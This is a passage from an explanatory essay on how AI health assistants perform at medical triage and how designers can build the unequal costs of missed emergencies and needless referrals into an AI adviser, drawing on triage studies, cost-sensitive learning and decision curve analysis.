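OpenAI objected that the test did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Medical Economics quotes a spokesperson who argued that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations, where they can answer follow-up questions. The researchers' prompt ruled out a conversation by telling ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question first.

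Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one version of each of the 60 vignettes in four formats. The first was the original prompt, and the second kept the original wording but let the model answer freely. The other two used a rewrite of the vignette as a patient might phrase it, with no facts added or removed, and asked for either a free answer or a single letter. A doctor checked the rewrites.

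The table shows how often the models sent the four emergency vignettes to the emergency department.

| Vignette | Original prompt | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
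| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

Two language models judged the free answers. The counts are from the first judge, and the percentages in the last row combine both. The judges differed most on the ketoacidosis case without measurements, where the first recorded an emergency referral in 3 of 12 answers to the patient's wording and the second in 6.

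With the patient's wording, under-triage was 50% for free answers and 21% for single-letter answers to the same message. Most free answers to the ketoacidosis case without measurements told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The researchers had instructed the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore contingencies, so the judges often recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours". They gave that rating to every free answer they scored as under-triage on these four vignettes.

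Free answers sometimes look more urgent than multiple-choice ones. In an earlier experiment with their own description of an asthma attack, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran five models 25 times in each format. Three of the models chose the emergency department in only 0, 4 and 6 runs when they had to pick a letter, but in all 25 runs when they answered freely. The researchers first concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' triage, but they withdrew that general claim after the fuller replication pointed in the opposite direction.

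The replication also has limits. Each format produced new answers, so the differences between formats combine changes in the advice with changes in how the judges scored it. The researchers also tested the underlying models rather than ChatGPT Health. In the released data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the same four prompts, so the six models' under-triage rate of 17% should be compared with 25%, which is based on four answers, rather than with 52%.

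Across all 60 vignettes, free-form answers to the patient's wording erred slightly more often towards too much urgency, with 170 judgements of over-triage and 137 of under-triage. Over-triage was more than twice as common as under-triage when the vignette included measurements, but slightly less common when it gave only symptoms (94 judgements to 103).

### Scoring conditional advice

Models give conditional advice so often that how a test scores it can determine the result. By a keyword count, 60% of the free-form answers to patient-style messages made escalation depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question.

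In an invented example, 100 people describe symptoms that suggest ketoacidosis, and 40 of them have it. As in the running example, a miss counts as a loss of 24 units and a needless trip to hospital as a loss of 1. We assume that a home ketone test is accurate and adds no loss.

| Advice | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Go to hospital now | 60 × 1 = 60 |
| See a doctor within 48 hours | 40 × 24 = 960 |
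| Test now and go if the result is high; everyone does so | 0 |
| The same advice, but a quarter of people skip the test and stay at home | 10 × 24 = 240 |

The conditional advice is scored like the second row if a judge records it as "within 48 hours", and like the first if the judge records it as "emergency department". The real loss depends on whether patients follow the advice. It is better than sending everyone to hospital only if fewer than about 6% of the sick patients fail to follow it. Neither study could measure that share, because no patients took part.

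When advice to seek emergency care is conditional, the type of condition also matters. A ketone test can settle the question in minutes, but some conditions are met only after the patient gets worse. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 58-year-old with diabetes who has numbness and swelling around the perineum and a low fever. This could be the start of Fournier gangrene, a fast-moving infection that needs urgent surgery. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended a routine appointment "today or tomorrow", and emergency care only if the temperature rose above 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or the pain became substantial. Two urologists judged that this advice could falsely reassure the patient and delay treatment. A scoring system that gave full credit for any mention of the emergency department would count the advice as safe.

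Doctors disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and reduced airflow together indicate impending respiratory failure. But the version of the case without these measurements is still labelled an emergency, and it accounts for 15 of the 28 asthma misses. The doctor who audited the replication did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer, and rated the sampled free answer to that version as safe. Some of the reported under-triage may therefore reflect disagreement about the right cut-off for this patient.

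### OpenEvidence and newer models

Running the same test on other products helps show whether under-escalation is a general feature of assistants. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran all 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors that retrieves medical literature before answering.

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
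| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Home-care cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Did remarks by others change the advice? | Yes, in borderline cases | No significant effect |

OpenEvidence missed 25% of emergencies when it had only symptoms and none when it had measurements. It gave no triage level in 65 responses. All of these were to prompts that lacked measurements and described patients who needed only home or routine care, so none was a missed emergency. Most members of the public would not use this product, and the two tests took place at different times.

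The two products were about equally over-cautious with patients who could stay at home, but one missed emergencies four times as often as the other. A single level of caution can't describe this difference, because each boundary between levels of care has its own cut-off. An assistant can be quick to recommend a doctor but slow to recommend the emergency department.

Two tests from the summer of 2026 covered newer models. Cai and colleagues gave six models 50 urology vignettes in Chinese, three times each. Half of the vignettes were emergencies, and some contained misleading cues, such as a patient playing down the symptoms. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 questions about breathing problems and lung disease. In both tests, the models gave free-form answers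 and doctors classified the advice. The table shows each model's errors in 150 responses.

| Model | Test | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 3.0 | Urology | 9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Urology | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | Urology | 5 | 4 |
| Ant Afu | Urology | 4 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Urology | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Urology | 13 | 16 |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | Respiratory | 7 | 8 |
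| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Respiratory | 14 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 | Respiratory | 20 | 11 |

Five models advised too little urgency more often than too much, and four did the opposite. The difference was more than four responses only for Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant, and Grok. Ant Afu more often advised too much urgency, and Grok too little.

In the urology test, most errors were in choosing between a routine appointment and staying at home. The published rates imply that the six models together missed the emergency in 6 of 450 responses to emergency cases and needlessly sent patients to the emergency department in 5 of the other 450 responses. Five of the six misses came from Claude.

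The respiratory results are more worrying. Among the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%. These cases were already at the most urgent level, so the assistants could only err by rating them as less urgent. The percentages are best read as approximate, because the published counts don't quite add up. ChatGPT-5.5 gave 42 acceptable answers and 4 that were not urgent enough, which leaves 4 of the 50 unexplained. Only 2 of its 150 answers lacked a clear recommendation, so those can't account for all 4.

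Results from smaller studies also differ. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested one model on Japanese vignettes and found that it under-triaged cases with warning signs even at settings that made its answers more repeatable. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* reports more over-triage than under-triage for both ChatGPT (15% and 5%) and OpenEvidence (20% and 10%). All three models in that test recognised every case in the highest-risk category.

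### When patients could stay at home

Older evidence shows a much stronger tendency towards too much care, at least for minor problems. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well people and software judge whether and where to seek care. The table gives the average share of correct answers at three levels of urgency.

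| Correct advice | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 75% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-emergency care | 70% | 94% | 71% |
| Self-care | 42% | 11% | 36% |

An assistant that told everybody to see a doctor would score 0% on the first row, 100% on the second and 0% on the third. The language models' results look like a milder version of this. They were no better than laypeople at recognising emergencies and much worse at recognising when someone could stay at home. Only four of the 19 studies tested language models, mostly GPT-3 and GPT-4, and most of the 19 used clear-cut invented cases.

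Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health also tended towards middle levels of urgency. They suggest that very urgent and very minor cases may be rare in training data, but did not test that explanation.

More recent models still rarely advise self-care unless the prompt changes. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, gave ten ChatGPT models 45 descriptions that real people had posted on a medical advice site. With an ordinary prompt, the models recommended self-care in only 13% of the cases where it was appropriate. The mistakes on these cases, all towards too much care, made up about two thirds of all errors. A prompt that told the models to compare the case with familiar ones and imagine how the decision would play out raised the 13% to 30%. Only two of the descriptions were emergencies, because few people who ask such questions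 have one, so the test provides little evidence about missed emergencies.

Symptom checkers, many of which follow fixed rules, have shifted from over-triage toward under-triage. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* compared apps from 2015 and 2020 on the same 45 vignettes. In 2015 they made 2.8 over-triage errors for every under-triage error. By 2020 the ratio was 1.1, and the apps missed more than 40% of emergencies. Median accuracy hardly changed, going from 59% to 56%. Because apps that predate today's chatbots also under-triaged, under-triage in an assistant does not by itself show that reward training is the cause.

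### Hospital records and real users

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on real patient records, which are less tidy than vignettes. The records covered 39,375 patients from an emergency department in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best models matched the urgency level that doctors had assigned in 61.7% of cases, compared with an average of 89% in the urology test. Some of the gap comes from a harder task, because the hospital used a five-level scale and its doctors had seen the patients. The 61.7% figure measures agreement with doctors, whose own cut-offs may reflect regret or fear of lawsuits, and it does not show whether the models over-triaged or under-triaged more often. In an earlier test that Cai and colleagues cite, ChatGPT over-triaged 38.7% of 10,980 queries about 61 emergency scenarios and under-triaged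 13.7%.

Outcomes also depend on how people use the assistant. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to work through medical scenarios with one of three language models or with whatever they would normally use. Given the scenarios directly, the models chose the right level of care 56% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 45% of the time, no better than the control group. These users often left out important details and did not always follow a correct suggestion.

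The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but it still weakens both main interpretations of the ChatGPT Health results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues expect a conversation to fill in the missing facts, but the trial's users did poorly despite having conversations. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their error rates are probably a lower limit because real messages are less complete. That is plausible for the asthma case, but a vaguer message could also make an assistant more cautious, as happened in the home-care cases without measurements. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on both studies, Ranji concludes that performance in real triage will be the decisive test, and he thinks clinicians still have the advantage there.

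### Whether under-escalation is systematic

These results do not support the claim that assistants systematically under-escalate borderline cases. The direction of error changes with the product, the format and the boundary between levels, and the largest test of borderline cases counted both the higher and the lower level of urgency as correct, so it cannot show whether assistants favor the lower one. The results better support a narrower claim, that some assistants under-escalate when the danger lies in how an illness will progress over the next hours or days. In the asthma attack, early ketoacidosis and early Fournier gangrene cases, the patient looks fairly well at the time of asking, and the reason to go to hospital is what may happen next.

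An assistant that makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms could still be escalating too rarely. With the losses in the running example, the 6 missed emergencies in the urology test account for a loss of 144 units, and the 5 needless referrals account for a loss of 5. Lowering the cut-off would have been worthwhile if it prevented one miss for every 23 extra referrals.

The published tests can't show whether any assistant does so, because their vignettes have a reference level but no probability of serious disease. If a patient with possible appendicitis has a 3% chance of needing emergency care, "see a doctor tomorrow" is the right advice under a 4% cut-off. At 10%, the same advice is under-escalation, yet the tests would accept either that advice or emergency care as correct. A better test would give each borderline vignette a probability based on follow-up of similar patients, state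 the cost ratio, and record which of the two accepted levels the assistant chose.

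## Building unequal costs into an AI adviser

A designer who has chosen a cost ratio, such as 24 for chest pain, can build it into the model's training, the cut-off, or a limit on how many cases the adviser may miss. The adviser can also pass doubtful cases to a person. Several of these methods can produce the same advice for the same patient, but they change what the number shown to the user means.

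### Weighting sick cases in training

A model normally learns by fitting its probabilities to past patients, each of whom counts equally. In cost-sensitive learning, the designer makes some of them count for more. Suppose each sick patient counts 24 times. Among a hundred similar patients with a 3% risk, the three sick ones now count as 72 and the healthy ones still count as 97. The probability that fits best is 72/169, or about 43%. In general, a weight of $w$ turns a true probability $p$ into

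$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

| True chance of disease | Chance reported with a weight of 24 |
|---|---|
| 0.17% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 11% |
| 3% | 43% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 73% |

Patients stay in the same order, but every probability is too high. A true probability of 4% now appears as 50%, so software that flags everyone above 50% will flag exactly the patients whose true probability is above 4%, the right cut-off.

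Removing healthy patients from the training data has the same effect. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how many to remove. If the software uses a 50% cut-off, the designer should multiply the number of healthy patients by $p^*/(1-p^*)$, which is 1/24 here. A hospital with records of 300 sick patients and 9,700 healthy ones would keep all the sick ones and about 404 of the healthy ones.

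Elkan proved the theorem but recommended a different approach for the standard methods of the time, which was to train on the data as they are and then apply the costs to the resulting probabilities. Elkan argued that changing the balance of cases had little effect on what those methods learned. Keeping the costs separate also helps when they vary from case to case, as in Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, where the loss depends on the size of the transaction. In medicine, a work-up may be more dangerous for a frail patient, and a doctor who sees a 3% probability that hasn't been adjusted for costs can use a higher cut-off for that patient.

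Developers often weight or resample cases to compensate for a disease's rarity rather than to reflect the costs of errors. An ordinary model gives hardly anyone a probability above 50% for a rare disease, so developers rebalance the data until sick and healthy patients count equally as groups. The implied cost ratio then depends on prevalence, however harmful a miss may be. It is about 32 at a prevalence of 3% and 99 at 1%. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system whose developers gave monitoring periods containing an event a weight of about 22, because only 4.4% of periods contained one. They avoided resampling because it would distort the base rate. But weighting can distort the probabilities in the same way, so scores from such a model need recalibrating before a doctor reads them as probabilities.

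*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) measured the distortion in models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The training data had 4.2 benign tumours for every malignant one, so the formula predicts that balancing the data would multiply the odds of cancer by 4.2. The calibration results imply that the actual multiplier was between 3.7 and 4.5. With a multiplier of 4.2, a woman with a true risk of 10% would get a reported risk of about 32%.

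Balancing raised sensitivity at the 50% cut-off from about 30% to around 70% and lowered specificity from 96% to about 76%, but it didn't make the models better at ranking patients. Lowering the original model's cut-off to 19% gave much the same result without changing its probabilities. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, also found that resampling, changing the costs and moving the cut-off all gave the same trade-offs between false positives and false negatives.

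Later tests covered more diseases and methods. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, compared three ways of balancing the data on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. None improved ranking, and all three generally worsened calibration. Developers can easily overlook this harm. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed a popular method that creates artificial cases of the rarer class and found that none of the 71 empirical studies it examined reported a calibration measure.

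The formula describes a model that fits the weighted data perfectly, and real models can behave differently. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that weighting raised the average calibration error of two tree-based methods only from 5.2 to 5.8 percentage points. Four of the five datasets were only mildly unbalanced, and weights may have little effect on trees that already separate the training cases almost completely. Liu also found that one recalibration step, which adjusts the scores to match frequencies in fresh data, corrected the miscalibration caused by artificial cases. In simulations summarised in the SMOTE review, Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration didn't always work. A developer who uses weights therefore has to check calibration on patients in their natural proportions.

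### Counting the cost twice

Suppose a hospital trains its model with a weight of 24 and also tells its doctors to investigate chest pain above 4%. The patient at 3% appears as 43% and gets the work-up. So does a patient with a 0.5% risk, who appears as 11%. The reported figure reaches 4% when the true one is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+24^2}\approx 0.17\%$$

This is the cut-off that came from squaring regrets. The hospital has accidentally become extremely regret-averse, because it is treating a miss as 576 times as bad as a needless work-up when the developers and the doctors both meant 24 times.

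If the model behaves as the formula predicts, dividing the reported odds by 24 turns 43% back into 3%. It is safer to keep the probability calibrated and apply the cost ratio once, where users can see it. The screen could read: "3% chance of dangerous disease. This hospital investigates above 4%, because it treats a missed case as 24 times as bad as an unnecessary work-up." A doctor who disagrees with the 24 can then change it without guessing whether the 3% already includes a cost adjustment.

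Unequal costs can also be counted twice without any weighting. A vendor may choose a low cut-off for safety, and a hospital that doesn't know this may lower it again. Doctors who label training cases may record doubtful ones as disease to be safe, which makes the model's probabilities too high before anyone picks a cut-off.

An assistant that gives only advice provides no number that a user could apply a cut-off to. The unequal costs have to be built into its instructions or its training. For example, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned a language model to follow a cost rule.

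### A cautious cut-off in use

DERM, a British system for assessing skin lesions, already uses a very cautious cut-off. A member of staff photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens, and DERM classifies the image. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, says that patients with a benign result leave the urgent cancer pathway with advice on when to come back. A dermatologist reviews the rest. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access* reports that the hospital discharges patients this way without a dermatologist checking the result, which frees over 35% of dermatologist appointments.

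*Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) pooled the published studies and estimated DERM's sensitivity for cancer at 96.1% and its specificity at 65.4%. According to NICE, about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer. These figures give the following results for 1,000 lesions.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a dermatologist | 58 | 325 |
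| Discharged | 2 | 615 |

The saving across all referrals is smaller because about a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for DERM, such as those covered by hair or under a nail. Specificity ranged from 45% to 73% across studies.

Compared with a perfect dermatologist who sees everyone, DERM avoids 615 needless appointments for every 2.3 cancers it misses. This is worthwhile if a missed cancer is less than about 260 times as bad as a needless appointment. That threshold treats all missed cancers alike, although a basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads and a melanoma can kill. Real dermatologists also miss cancers. In one study that NICE considered, DERM caught 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patients in person caught 93.8%. In another, DERM caught 94.0% and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97.0%. NICE's committee saw no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than either group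 of dermatologists, but neither study tested for equivalence, and the second study's results are compatible with DERM having a sensitivity as low as 85%.

A second reader makes the system more cautious. NICE cites an estimate that human review would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which means roughly two more cancers caught per 1,000 lesions. At two hospitals, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges. Overturning the same share of the 617 discharges in the table would bring back about 250 to 310 people, or around 140 to 170 for each extra cancer caught. A health service that pays for this review implies a cost ratio at least that high.

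NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* allows the use of DERM while the health service gathers more evidence. It requires human review for people with black or brown skin, for whom there is little data.

Once nobody rechecks discharged patients, a hospital may stop learning about missed diagnoses. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026), Nash, Vaz and colleagues raise this problem for systems that clear X-rays without a radiologist, which British law doesn't yet permit. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. The sample has to be large, because if 4 in 1,000 cleared patients have the disease, an audit of 1,000 will find about four, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 1%.

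### A guaranteed miss rate

Instead of choosing a cost ratio, a designer can set a limit on misses, such as 2% of sick patients. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for meeting such a limit with any model, even one whose probabilities are poorly calibrated. For chest pain it would work like this:

1. Collect patients known to have had the disease, whom the developers did not use in training. Suppose there are 499.
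2. Run the model on them and record their scores.
3. Start with a high cut-off and lower it until the number of misses, $m$, satisfies $(m+1)/(499+1)\le 2\%$. This allows at most nine misses.
4. Use that cut-off for new patients.

The proof ranks the next sick patient's score together with those of the 499 known cases. If the new patient comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places. The adviser misses the patient only if the score is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10/500, or 2%. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new patient. Because of it, no cut-off can meet a 2% limit with fewer than 49 known cases, and the adviser has to flag everyone.

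The method assumes that old and new patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new scanner, a different hospital or an epidemic can break this assumption. The method also assumes that the loss has a maximum and never rises as the adviser becomes more cautious. Misses can't increase, because lowering the cut-off never creates one, but the total loss in the running example can, because extra caution adds needless work-ups. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise with caution, the basic method can exceed its limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the chosen setting is stable, meaning that it hardly depends on any single case.

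Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps. They set a 10% limit on the average share of a polyp's area that the model failed to mark. They used 1,000 images to choose the setting and checked it on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%. A model can meet this kind of limit and still miss a few polyps entirely.

The 2% limit for chest pain is also an average, over patients and over all the sets of 499 cases that the hospital might have collected. With any one set, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 3.4%. The miss rate can differ between groups too. If a tenth of sick patients have unusual symptoms and the adviser misses 11% of them, it still meets the limit if it misses only 1% of the others.

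The limit caps the miss rate at 2%, however many false alarms that takes. A weak model might have to flag nearly everyone to meet it, while a strong one might flag a fifth of patients. Choosing 2% is still a value judgement, and it is harder to examine than an explicit cost ratio because the ratio it implies depends on the model. The method is most useful when a regulator or hospital has already set an acceptable miss rate, or when nobody trusts the model's probabilities.

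### Prediction sets as advice

Conformal prediction, the older method behind this one, produces a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a doctor who uses such a set to assess photographs of skin conditions online. If the set contains psoriasis and melanoma, the doctor can't tell whether melanoma has a probability of 40% or 1%, because the set doesn't rank its members. A doctor who wants to minimise expected loss needs that probability. Hullman and colleagues show that such a doctor has no single best way to use the set, whereas a calibrated probability leads directly to a decision.

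Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that a doctor who cares only about the worst case should treat every diagnosis in the set as possible and use maximin. A set that includes a dangerous disease therefore usually leads to the work-up, however unlikely the disease is.

The set can also leave out a dangerous disease. Suppose a patient's chest pain has a 70% chance of being a strained muscle, 25.5% of being acid reflux and 4.5% of being something dangerous. The two harmless causes cover 95.5%, so a 95% set may include only those. But the patient should still get the work-up, because 4.5% is above the cut-off. A designer could prevent this by guaranteeing coverage for each disease separately, which requires enough past cases of each.

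Users may also take the 95% as a statement about the patient in front of them, but it describes the long-run average, and coverage may be much lower for some kinds of patient. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual without assumptions about how the data arise.

Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that doctors should avoid these sets. A set may remind a busy doctor of a diagnosis they had not considered, and an ambiguous one may prompt them to gather more evidence. They cite an experiment in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set. Calibrated probabilities have a weakness too. A calibrated 3% can be the wrong figure for a decision if it leaves out what the doctor learned by examining the patient.

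### Passing the case on

For a borderline case, the adviser can often do better than choose between waiting and a full work-up. Suppose it can ask a doctor to review the case by telephone, at a cost of 0.2 units. The doctor recognises 90% of sick patients, who then get the work-up, and correctly reassures 80% of healthy ones. The average loss from a review is

$$0.2+p\times0.1\times24+(1-p)\times0.2\times1=0.4+2.2p$$

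For the patient at 3%, review has an expected loss of 0.47, compared with 0.72 for waiting and 0.97 for the work-up. Review is the best option for any risk between 1.8% and 19%. If doctors are so busy that the review itself counts as a loss of 0.5 units, the range narrows to 3.2–9.4%, and waiting is better for the patient at 3%.

Human review helps only through what the reviewer adds to the AI's assessment. A doctor who reads the same description as the AI may add very little, and one who has seen the AI's score may just agree with it. Sometimes a test, such as the home ketone test for suspected ketoacidosis, is a better choice than a human reviewer.

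*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for deferring cases in content moderation. A second model estimates whether a language model's decision is correct, and the case goes to a person when the expected cost of an error is too high. The system sends cases with missing evidence to a senior reviewer and cases with unclear rules to the people who write the rules. A medical adviser could use the same distinction. A missing blood result calls for a test, but when the probability is clear and the cost ratio is in dispute, more tests won't resolve the disagreement. The paper also reports that asking the model to reason step by step inflated its confidence, which would make it defer too rarely.

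Screening programmes can divide cases in a similar way. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a system that tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists still read these, though more quickly than the others. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read them, the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 29.9%) and recalled 15% fewer women. This assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as well if they no longer saw those tagged as normal.

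The model with better overall performance is not always the safer choice for this job. Mass General Brigham's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a method that marks where a model is reliable enough to confirm disease, where it is reliable enough to rule disease out, and where a person should decide (the "Gray Zone"). When the researchers applied it to two cancer-screening algorithms, the one with better overall performance was less safe under the strictest requirement. This can happen because safely ruling out disease depends on the few sick patients to whom the model gives the lowest scores, and they hardly affect measures of overall performance.

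### Judging the result by net benefit

Decision curve analysis compares these designs with a single measure, net benefit. For $N$ patients, it is

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\times\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

$TP$ is the number of sick patients the adviser flags, and $FP$ is the number of healthy patients it flags. At a 4% cut-off, 24 needless work-ups offset the benefit of finding one case.

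The table uses 10,000 invented chest-pain patients, 300 of whom have the disease. It shows one calibrated model at three cut-offs, along with the two policies that need no model.

| Policy | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work up nobody | 0 | 0 | 97.0% | 0 |
| Work up everybody | 300 | 9,700 | 3.0% | −0.0104 |
| Cut-off of 50% | 60 | 40 | 97.2% | 0.0058 |
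| Cut-off of 4% | 270 | 1,940 | 80.3% | 0.0189 |
| Cut-off of 0.17% (cost counted twice) | 299 | 7,760 | 22.4% | −0.0024 |

The 4% cut-off has the highest net benefit, equivalent to finding 189 of the sick patients with no needless work-ups. The 50% cut-off is the most accurate but gives less than a third of that benefit. Counting the cost twice catches all but one of the sick patients but has a lower net benefit than sending everybody home.

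A decision curve repeats this calculation for a range of cut-offs, which helps when doctors disagree about the cost ratio. In the ovarian study, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that models trained on balanced data had negative net benefit at cut-offs of 30% and above, so a surgeon using one of those cut-offs would have done better to ignore the models. The basic formula leaves out the cost of running the adviser. If the adviser sends cases for review, the designer should subtract the cost of the reviews and count the final decisions instead of the model's first answers.

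### Asking users about regret

Someone still has to supply the cut-off. Tsalatsanis and colleagues propose deriving it from two questions, each answered from 0 to 100: how much would you regret failing to give a treatment that the patient turned out to need, and how much would you regret giving one that the patient turned out not to need? Dividing the first answer by the second gives the cost ratio.

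They prefer an overall rating of regret to the usual methods, such as asking people what gamble they would accept, or how much of their life they would give up, to avoid a state of health. Those methods take longer, are harder to understand and can give biased answers. A treatment may also have many good and bad effects, and rating regret overall means the doctor doesn't have to value each one separately.

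The scale works well for moderate ratios but poorly for a disease like the one in the running example.

| Regret at a miss | Regret at a needless work-up | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 4 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

The patient at 3% should wait if the second answer is 4 and should get the work-up if it is 3. Few people could say which of those describes their feelings. The raters who scored an assistant's advice out of 10 had the same difficulty, because the top of the scale limits how much worse a miss can be. (Tsalatsanis and colleagues state that a doctor with no regret about needless treatment has a cut-off of 100%. Their own formula gives zero, so software should follow the formula.)

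A second question could check the answer by asking how many people the doctor would work up to find one case. A 4% cut-off means accepting up to 25 work-ups per case found. If the doctor's ratings imply a limit of 11 but the direct answer is 50, the doctor doesn't have a settled ratio, and the adviser should treat the cut-off as somewhere between 2% and 9%.

Tsalatsanis and colleagues would compare each doctor's cut-off with the decision curve to see whether that doctor should use the model, treat everyone or treat no one. They also describe an opposing view that researchers should study the curve once and tell clinicians whether to use the model. Studying the curve once is enough if the model has the highest net benefit at every cut-off from 2% to 9%. Doctors with different ratios could then all use the model, although they would still disagree about the patient at 3%.

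## Whose losses and whose regret should count

The ratio of 24 in the running example compares the harm a missed disease does to the patient with the harm of a needless work-up. Other people can lose too. A family may blame itself after a death, a doctor may face a lawsuit, and everyone else in the emergency queue waits longer. An adviser's cut-off could include any of these losses, and the choice of which to include affects who goes to hospital.

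### Regret as a harm

The best argument for counting regret is that it is painful. Parents whose feverish child dies after they kept her at home may regret it for decades, and it seems arbitrary to count the pain of a needle but not theirs. Expected value can include regret as part of the loss. For the patient at 3%, the work-up becomes the better choice once regret adds more than about 8.3 units to the loss from a miss, roughly a third of the harm from the miss. This assumes that nobody regrets a needless work-up. If regret increases both losses by the same proportion, the cut-off stays at 4%.

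*More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* reports that patients' regret over a recent health decision averaged 11.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. About 43% of patients had no regret, 45% had mild regret and 12% had moderate to strong regret. The patients with the highest scores most often mentioned decisions such as seeing a surgeon, taking medication or waiting for a specialist, so regret followed both treatment and delay. But few everyday decisions end in catastrophe, and patients who die can't answer a questionnaire, so a designer can't use these figures to work out how much to add for regret over a missed heart attack.

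The philosopher Dana Howard, in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, points out that if only the pain of regret matters, relieving the pain is as good a response as changing the decision. Suppose regret would add 10 units to the loss from a missed diagnosis. For the patient at 3% risk, the average loss would then be 1.02 units from waiting and 0.97 from the work-up. If a clear explanation beforehand and support afterwards halved the regret, the average loss from waiting would fall to 0.87, and waiting would again be the better choice.

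People also tend to expect more regret than they later feel, according to research that Howard cites. Someone who predicts 10 units of regret but would feel only 5 chooses the work-up to avoid a harm twice as large as the one they would experience.

### When predicted regret is a reason

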